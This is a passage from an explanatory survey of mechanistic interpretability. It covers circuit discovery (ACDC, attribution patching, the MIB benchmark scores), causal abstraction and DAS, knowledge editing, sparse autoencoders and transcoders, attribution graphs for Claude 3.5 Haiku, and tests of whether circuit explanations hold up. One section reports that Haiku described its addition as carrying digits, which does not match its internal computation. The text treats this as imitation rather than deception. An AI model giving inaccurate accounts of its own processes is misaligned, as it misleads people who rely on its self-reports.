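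After scoring the components, the researcher has to decide which ones make up the circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a method that does this with real patching. ACDC treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between components. It works back from the output towards the input, replacing the value that passes along each edge with a corrupted one. If this barely changes the output probabilities, as measured by KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ), ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit. ACDC recovered most of the circuits that researchers had previously found by hand.

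Both methods still need good prompt pairs. *CircuitKIT* (2026) calls building them the practical bottleneck that has largely limited circuit discovery to a few standard tasks.

### Testing an algorithm with interchange interventions

A circuit shows which components matter, but a researcher may also have a theory about what those components compute. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) tests such theories by writing the proposed algorithm as a causal model with intermediate variables, then making the same intervention in the algorithm and the network.

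Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that it adds the first two and stores the result in a certain place before adding the third. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), but replaces the activations in that place with those from a run on (4, 5, 9). If the theory is right, the stored sum changes from 3 to 9 and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the place really stores the sum of the last two numbers, the output will be 1 + 14 = 15. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps for which the network gives the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy. An algorithm that passes every such test is a causal abstraction of the network.

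The interchange test is stricter than comparing ordinary outputs. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that does its task perfectly but fails the test for one proposed algorithm and location. The paper also introduces distributed alignment search (DAS) for variables spread over many neurons. DAS uses gradient descent to find directions in activation space such that swapping activations along them gives the outputs predicted by the proposed algorithm.

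Because DAS chooses directions by their effect, it may find some that work in unusual ways. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) froze the attention weights while patching. With the weights frozen, swapping the model's entire state at one point kept 90 percent of its effect, so the swap mostly did not act by changing where the model attends. Learned swaps had additional effects outside the intended route, largely through attention. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee that an intervention follows the model's normal mechanism, a problem related to patching illusions.

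### Benchmark scores

Since 2025, researchers have been able to compare these methods on a shared benchmark, MIB. One track tests circuits, and the other tests methods for locating variables, such as DAS. For circuits, MIB defines faithfulness like the normalised patching score, where 0 is the logit difference with everything corrupted and 1 is the full model's logit difference. MIB tests each method's circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 percent of the model. The method's CMD score is the average distance between these circuits' faithfulness and 1, so lower is better.

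*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports these CMD scores for Llama-3.1 8B. All four methods use attribution patching on edges, and the last two also average the gradients at several points, as in integrated gradients.

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
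| Mean ablation | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Resampled ablation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Resampled, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Resampled, gradients averaged over activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

The standard tasks are nearly solved on this measure, but school science questions are not, and averaging gradients doesn't help with them. New entries improved some scores by combining several methods or by discarding edges whose effect changed sign between samples.

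MIB's second circuit score, CPR, averages faithfulness itself, so circuits that do better than the model score higher. One method scored 3.20 on the indirect-object task with Gemma-2, meaning its circuits favoured the right name more than three times as strongly as the full model did. A circuit can score this high by leaving out components that make the right name less likely, such as the negative name movers. Such a circuit may be useful for improving performance, but it is a poor explanation of the model.

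Methods still ranked differently on the two scores in 2026. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared its method, which accounts for interactions between components, with a rival called MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task. The new method had the better average CMD, about 0.24 against MAttr's 0.92, but MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot. These circuits consist of whole heads and MLP layers, so the scores are not comparable with those in the table. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested a gradient method called RelP on circuits of neurons in Llama-3.1. RelP had the best CMD on three of the five tasks and the second best on the other two.

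Locating variables is harder. For the carried 1 in two-digit addition, DAS reached an interchange accuracy of 65 percent at the best layer of Llama-3.1, compared with 45 percent for swapping the whole activation vector. For the answer to a simple multiple-choice question, DAS reached 100 percent. Adding non-linear steps to DAS raised many of the scores. But Arad and colleagues, citing *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), warn that such flexible methods can find variables that are not in the model.

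MIB can't check a circuit against the correct one, because nobody knows the correct circuit for these models. Another benchmark, InterpBench, can, because its models are built to contain a known circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks test whether a method finds the right components, but not whether anyone can explain what those components do. It proposes a benchmark for these explanations, based on InterpBench.

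### Localisation and editing

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact tells researchers where to change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completed correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject of a prompt and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the activations of a few MLP layers. They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model give a false answer.

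Edits were no more successful at the layers where the fact seemed to be stored than at other layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between the localisation result and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the localisation result raised this to 94.8 percent.

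ROME's average scores were above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, and other goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and localisation never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and two models of up to six billion weights.

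Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. The place that carries a fact during a run isn't necessarily the best place to change it, so a successful edit is not evidence that the researchers found where the fact was stored.

Later work on changing models has had mixed results. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) trained only the components in a circuit for arithmetic. The best results came from training 3,000 to 3,500 components, nearly 80 percent of those available, so finding the circuit hardly narrowed the choice of what to train. *RESCUE* (2026) was more successful at repairing specific errors. Switching off less than 1 percent of the candidate rows in the MLP weights raised accuracy on reworded problems to 94 to 96 percent. Because the repair is itself an ablation, locating the error and fixing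 it are much closer to being the same task than they were for ROME. But these results required a new search on the reworded problems. In two cases, reusing the rows from the original wording gave accuracies 53 and 70 percentage points lower.

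## Tracing a computation through learned features

Patching can show that an attention head or an MLP layer matters for one behaviour, but the same component may do many unrelated things on other texts. Neurons are smaller parts, but many are polysemantic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds circuits out of learned features. Finding these features requires training a second network, and the circuit can only be as good as that network.

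### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations $x$, such as the residual stream at one token, and tries to copy it using a few learned features:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}.$$

The first step, the encoder, produces a list $f$ that is usually much longer than $x$. Each entry is the strength of one learned feature. The decoder then adds up the features' directions, which are the columns of $W_{dec}$, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises

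$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises errors in the copy, and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse copy. (The columns of $W_{dec}$ have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink $f$ and enlarge $W_{dec}$ to avoid the penalty.)

In the earlier superposition example, the bias that removed the false readings also reduced the true one from 1 to 0.69. Many newer designs avoid this by replacing the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which leaves a reading unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the true reading stays at 1 and the false ones are still set to 0.

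After training, researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it makes more likely.

### Transcoders

Sparse autoencoders describe activations, but they don't explain how an MLP layer turns one set of activations into the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out in 2024 that a learned feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing the feature's effect through the layer therefore requires tracking all of those neurons.

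Researchers proposed using a transcoder instead of a sparse autoencoder. It has the same encoder-decoder structure, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. A researcher can then follow the connections between learned features and ignore the neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each learned feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

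$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ lists the strengths of the features that read from layer $\ell'$. The cross-layer transcoder shortens circuits because models often repeat or amplify the same information over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer.

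The merging can also hide real steps. Suppose one layer turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and the next turns "Texas" into "Austin". A cross-layer transcoder could use a single Dallas feature that writes "Texas" to the first layer's output and "Austin" to the second's. This would predict both outputs perfectly with one active feature instead of two, so the sparsity penalty may favour it, but the resulting circuit would omit the Texas step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrated this kind of error in a toy model whose true circuit was known. It also found preliminary evidence in real language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

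### Building an attribution graph

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied cross-layer transcoders to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their transcoder had 30 million learned features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". They built a graph of how it does this as follows:

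1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations.
2. Replace the neurons in every MLP layer with the transcoder's learned features.
3. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output, so that every later activation matches the original run exactly.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run.
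5. Calculate how much each active feature, input token and error term contributes to each later feature and to the output.
6. Prune the parts that have little influence on the output.
7. Group learned features that play similar roles.

Freezing makes step 5 simple because the only nonlinearities left are the features' own thresholds. A source's contribution to a target is its activation multiplied by a weight, as in the earlier formula for the influence of one learned feature on another. Here the weight includes any influence that passes through the frozen attention heads. The contributions to a target add up to its input before the threshold.

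Pruning is necessary because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues first rescale the contributions to each node so that their absolute values add up to 1. If $A$ stands for the table of rescaled contributions, the influence along all paths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

For example, suppose Texas features directly supply 20 percent of the input to the output node. They also supply 60 percent of the input to "say Austin" features, which supply half of the input to the output node. The total influence of the Texas features on the output is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Pruning by this measure typically leaves 10 percent of the nodes and 0.2 percent of the connections.

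Researchers group the features by hand. In the finished graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and these combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin. Cross-layer transcoders tend to skip steps, which might account for some of these direct connections but can't explain why the Texas step appears.

The graph describes the model with its MLP layers replaced, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues intervened in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

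Changes in the model's answer are the best evidence here, because the interventions hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so their effects on learned features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the grouping and labelling, notes that other researchers found very similar two-step recall in Llama 3.1 8B.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

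With addition, researchers can check a learned feature on every problem of a given size. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and then recorded how each feature active on that prompt responded to all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99.

The graph shows several parallel routes. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92, which gives the approximate size of the answer. In another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate features for sums ending in 5, which gives the last digit. Together, these routes activate features for 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

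Between the features for the two numbers and the features for their sum are lookup features, such as one for "6 plus 9 in the last digit". A short proof shows why some intermediate step is necessary. A feature's input $h$ is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be above its threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. It would then also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which is wrong because neither sum is 5.

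The researchers tested the routes by reversing the sign of a group's activations. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit route but left the size estimate mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as if it had added two numbers ending in 9. But reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the graph doesn't predict the result of every intervention.

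The same lookup feature is active in texts that don't look like addition problems. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the volume's year of publication. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the shorter prompt. The graph doesn't rule out that some unexplained part of the model carries a 1, but Haiku's description leaves out the size estimate. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through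 a separate process. The mismatch is therefore not evidence of deception.

Labelling was unreliable even in this simple case. The researchers had mistaken a "6 plus 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5, because they had looked only at examples of text. They found the mistake when they looked at the full table of sums, but no such table exists for a feature that seems to represent harmful requests.

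### Limits of the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these, the graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, and the largest for an 18-layer research model had 11.5 percent. Without error terms, the 18-layer model with its MLP layers replaced chose the same next token as the original on only 50 percent of test prompts, all of which the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence. Adding the error terms restores the original outputs, but nobody can interpret the terms. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers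 couldn't trace what caused the refusal.

Ameisen and colleagues compared one learned feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes to the original model and to the linear version behind the graph. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged over further layers.

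Freezing attention means that the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that Haiku attended to that token because it came after "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also didn't show how Haiku picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues froze attention during their interventions too, so those tests couldn't reveal the missing part. Kamath and colleagues later extended the graphs to attention layers, but Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this work doesn't separate computations spread across several heads.

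A larger dictionary of learned features can replace one general feature with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even narrower features. In a small language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary, from about 4,000 to 32,000. This didn't happen when they split the weights instead. In the extreme case, a transcoder could have one feature for every training example. Its error would be very low, but its features would not capture any general rules.

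The graph normally includes only active features, but an inactive one can be essential to the explanation. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. If a familiar name suppresses them when Haiku doesn't know the answer, Haiku may make one up. The researchers looked for such inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

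### A test on a known mechanism

Researchers can also check the method by applying it where they already know much of the answer. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this for GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 MLP neurons that make years after the starting year more likely and earlier years less likely.

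Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 learned features. When the transcoder replaced the MLP layers, the model chose the same token as the original model 59 percent of the time. The graph contained features that favour larger numbers, which Goodfire found without the laborious experiments of the original study.

However, some features did not fit a simple comparison between years. One of the most influential promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison. A third, ranked 14th of 137, promoted small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires. Part of the difference from the original study may come from the prompts, because Goodfire selected features using one prompt and the original study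 combined many.

### Influence is not computation

Bushnaq and colleagues stress that an attribution graph shows only how strongly each part influenced others on one input, not the function that connects them. The graph for 36 + 59 therefore can't be used to add 36 and 58. A computational graph specifies operations that turn any input into an output, like the formula for the three-neuron network, so it could be used for both sums.

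Suppose a learned feature receives a contribution of 3 from each of two earlier features. It needs both if its threshold is 5 (AND), but either one is enough if its threshold is 2 (OR). The graph has the same two connections in both cases. A researcher could look up the threshold in the transcoder, but a new prompt changes the attention patterns, the error terms and the set of active features. Finding these requires running the original model again.

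The transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read general rules from them. The main obstacle was interference, in which two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. The weights made more sense when the researchers kept only features that are active on addition problems. For example, features for "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8" both fed into features for answers ending in 5. Outside such narrow areas, the researchers mostly found the connections hard to understand. Counting connections more heavily when their features are often active together removes much of the interference, but it also hides cases where one feature consistently keeps another inactive.

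### Comparison with simpler methods

Training these dictionaries takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion weights, would take about 3,800 hours to train on an H100, a processor used for AI. This is a reason to test whether simpler methods work as well.

Ordinary probes often work as well as learned features for detecting something already specified. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, reports that the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Probes using a few learned features mostly did not work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, although the team had expected them to because they would be easier to interpret. Results were also poor on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a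 model. The team concluded that it should have judged sparse autoencoders by such tasks from the start, because nobody knew how useful a somewhat lower reconstruction error was.

The comparison with neurons is less settled. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder gave a substantially better trade-off than neurons with weak activations set to zero. In 2026, however, Bushnaq and colleagues cited work arguing that circuits made of neurons are less unwieldy than researchers had thought. RelP's neuron circuits also scored well on benchmarks, which suggests that learned features aren't always necessary.

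Learned features have a clearer advantage when researchers don't know what to look for. The DeepMind team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for unexpected discoveries. Lindsey and colleagues see their graphs mainly as a source of hypotheses, which researchers may be able to test with something as simple as a linear probe.

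## Checking whether a circuit explanation is true

A circuit can pass the test its discoverers chose and still misdescribe the network. Wang and colleagues' circuit for identifying indirect objects, for example, left out other ways GPT-2 small could do the task. Researchers have since found several more ways results based on activations can mislead, and readers can ask for a check against most of them.

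### Uniqueness

The network with two routes had two equally good circuits by design. To see whether trained networks have the same problem, Méloux and colleagues trained some that were small enough to check every candidate circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive OR. They ran each of its possible circuits on its own and found 85 that always gave the right output. They also tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, a circuit had 536 readings that fitted its activations, or about 45,500 in total across the 85 circuits.

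They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. They tried only two algorithms, but found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. This result is more worrying than the one for circuits, because the circuits only had to give the right outputs, while the placements had to predict the effects of interventions.

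In another network trained on the same task, one neuron has two contradictory readings that both fit all the activations. The neuron's activation is low when exactly one input is 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when both are 1. If a researcher counts the neuron as "on" above 0.151, it detects equal inputs, and the output neuron reverses this to get exclusive OR. If the threshold is 0.397, the neuron detects that both inputs are 1. The output neuron then does not use this result and copies a neighbouring neuron that has already computed exclusive OR.

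The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four tasks.

These results don't show how common the problem is in language models, because nobody can count every explanation of one. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why it would.

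### Sensitivity to the analyst's choices

In a large model, one can still ask whether two competent analysts would find the same circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) treats this as a practical legal question. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation of each system's general logic. A provider could file a circuit, but the filing would be worth little if a second analyst using the same model and software would have found a different one.

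Mahale tested this on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task by varying seven choices:

- the objective used to search for the circuit
- the type of ablation
- the source of the corrupted prompts
- the metric
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which selects the prompts

Every option came from published software. Mahale fixed the plan in advance, including a program that turned each circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour came mainly from early, middle or late layers, and whether it involved few or many components. The study ran 15,840 combinations of options, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

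Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement, from 41 percent of the combinations, was that many components, mainly in early layers, produce the behaviour. The next most common, from 28 percent, was that a few components, mainly in late layers, produce it. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of their connections. The choice of metric had the most influence, and always using the same one reduced the disagreement to 59 percent.

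These figures probably overstate how much careful analysts would disagree. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits chose the right name only about half the time, so many analysts would have rejected them. Differences in size also caused much of the disagreement. When Mahale compared circuits with equal numbers of connections and looked only at the layers, 27 percent of pairs disagreed, versus 38 percent for random circuits of the same sizes. The circuits therefore contain some information about where the behaviour comes from. Wang and colleagues' circuit spans many layers, so a statement that names only early or only late layers is incomplete.

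The disagreement would matter less if different circuits carried out the same computation. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits gave the right answer on the same examples. They agreed 60 percent of the time, hardly better than chance given how often each circuit was right (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the circuits were not interchangeable.

Mahale proposes that a provider should file a statement only if a large share of the defensible analyses lead to it. The study set the required share at 80, 90 or 95 percent, so 41 percent is too low at every level. The simplest statement for a person affected by a decision had only two possible versions, and even it reached only 73 percent. The study covered one model and one task, so it can't show that circuits are always too unstable to file. But any provider could follow the same procedure of listing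 the defensible choices, fixing the rule for turning circuits into statements, and reporting the share of analyses that agree.

### Random networks

Researchers can test an interpretability method by running it on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so if the method seems to find learned structure there, it must be picking up something else. Some saliency maps and several activation-based methods fail this test.

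*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test in which a BERT model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted whether it was positive better than chance. The correlations are the kind of false positive that appears when researchers run many tests without correcting for their number. The probe, however, could have learned to recognise words such as "awful", because even a random network turns different words into different activations. Researchers should therefore report how much better a probe does on the trained network than on a copy with random weights.

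Sparse autoencoders can also produce convincing results on random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. In a common automated test, a language model described each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge which marked tokens activated the feature. In many settings, particularly with larger models, the random copies scored about as high as the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where every occurrence of a token had a new random embedding.

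The learned features suggest why. In an untrained network, one feature responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant coaches or shoes, and another responded to "papers". Such features are easy to describe, but they only identify a word. Heap and colleagues could tell trained networks from random ones by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which didn't happen in the random ones. The result is therefore a reason not to treat the automated score as proof, but it doesn't discredit every learned feature.

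In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but made part of the autoencoder random. Some versions had a fixed random encoder or decoder. Another could adjust its decoder directions only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for using a few features to detect concepts, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

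The restricted versions could still learn something, because the rest of each autoencoder was trained normally. The limit on the decoder directions is also loose, since a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting value. The scores are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, but they don't show that it has found nothing.

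A second experiment by Korznikov and colleagues is harder to dismiss because they built synthetic activations, each with 100 entries, from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71 percent of the variance in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations well even when most of its features are wrong.

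Even interchange interventions can succeed on a random network if the method for locating variables is flexible enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that does the task. The main conditions are that each layer's activations still determine the input and that some setting of them produces each possible output. A sufficiently complicated function can then compute the value of any variable in the algorithm from the activations. After a swap, it can produce activations that make the network give the same output as the algorithm. Because the match comes from the added function, it provides no information about how the network works.

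The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but in the experiments, Pythia models with random weights reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on the indirect-object task with flexible functions, even though they couldn't do the task. When the researchers allowed only linear functions, as ordinary DAS does, interchange accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training. The flexible functions failed on names that were not in their training data. High interchange accuracy is therefore much more convincing if it comes from a simple function, holds for new inputs, and disappears on a random network.

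*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising a single block, or using a partly trained version of the model, as the comparison. If a researcher claims that a particular block computes something, randomising only that block is a more direct test than randomising every weight.

### Compensation after an ablation

Ablating a component can change what later components do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off components during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. A small effect from ablating a component is therefore not evidence that the component is unimportant, as Wang and colleagues saw when they ablated the name movers.

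A component that seems to take over for an ablated one may have been opposing it. Suppose that one neuron adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1. Ablating the first neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by 3 instead of 4. The later neuron looks like a partial backup, although it has only stopped subtracting. The drop of 3 correctly measures the total effect of removing the first neuron, but that neuron's direct contribution is 4.

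Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair works this way. A backup that switches on only after damage should respond suddenly at some point, whereas a constant opponent should respond in proportion. They therefore varied the strength of the main component's signal, $\lambda$, in small steps. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it contains no information about the answer, and at −1 it has its value from a prompt with the opposite answer. The later component's contribution to the right answer was close to a straight line:

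$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A component with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight. In the example above, own is 0 and $\gamma$ is −1, so the contribution is −1 normally and 0 after the ablation.

Ahmad and colleagues tested four models with seven to nine billion weights on true-or-false questions. They selected 81 later components for their links to words such as "true" and "false". Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. The proportions may be different for other components. Lines fitted at $\lambda$ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test were counterweights. These results don't rule out real backups in other tasks.

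The same experiments show why ablations are hard to compare. Setting an activation to zero may remove all of the signal on one prompt and only part of it on another. Testing several ablation strengths avoids this problem. Ablating components together as well as separately can reveal backup components.

### Dormant routes

DAS and similar methods patch along a direction in activation space and leave the rest of the activations alone. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that this can switch on a route that the network never normally uses. A network with three neurons is enough to show how:

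- $h_1$ copies the input $x$ but isn't connected to the output.
- $h_2$ is always 0, but connects to the output with a weight of 2.
- $h_3$ copies $x$ and connects to the output with a weight of 1.

The output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which always equals $x$, and only $h_3$ carries the information. For $x = 1$ the activations are (1, 0, 1), and for $x = 3$ they are (3, 0, 3). Suppose a researcher patches from the second run into the first along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The patch raises $h_1 + h_2$ from 1 to 3 by adding 1 to each neuron. The activations become (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

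The output changed only because the patch activated $h_2$, which is 0 in every normal run, so the experiment only seems to show that the network stores $x$ along this direction. Replacing the whole activations of $h_1$ and $h_2$ exposes the mistake, because it gives (3, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

The same thing can happen in a language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites an indirect-object task experiment in which patching one direction in an MLP layer lowered the logit difference by 46.7 percent, while patching the entire layer raised it by 8 percent. Such a gap is a warning sign but not proof, because a direction that the original researchers considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at that location.

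A more specific test is to remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output, then patch along the rest. In the example, only $h_2$ remains, and patching it does nothing because it is 0 in both runs. Researchers can also check how much the remaining part varies on ordinary inputs. Checking the size of the patch isn't enough, because a swap along one direction never moves the activations further than swapping all of them would.

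### Choosing between surviving explanations

Several explanations may pass all these tests. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions two published explanations of the same model that contradict each other, although both seemed valid. The paper discusses which qualities of an explanation are good reasons to prefer it.

Simplicity is the most obvious criterion for choosing between explanations, but it has several meanings. It can refer to the number of parts in an explanation, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that would generate it. An explanation with one neuron and a table of a hundred answers has fewer parts than one with three neurons and a short rule, but its description is longer. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. In their experiments, preferring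 smaller circuits didn't narrow the explanations to one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend two qualities besides simplicity. An explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that no small change improves the balance between fit and complexity. It should also be fruitful, meaning that it predicts results nobody used to construct it. Wang and colleagues' circuit passed such a test by correctly predicting that repeating "Mary" would cause errors. Fruitfulness is the better tie-breaker because a new experiment can prove an explanation wrong, whereas simplicity depends on the chosen measure.

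Richer interventions are one way to find such predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out as well as those it includes. In the network with two routes, this requirement would rule out both single-neuron circuits.

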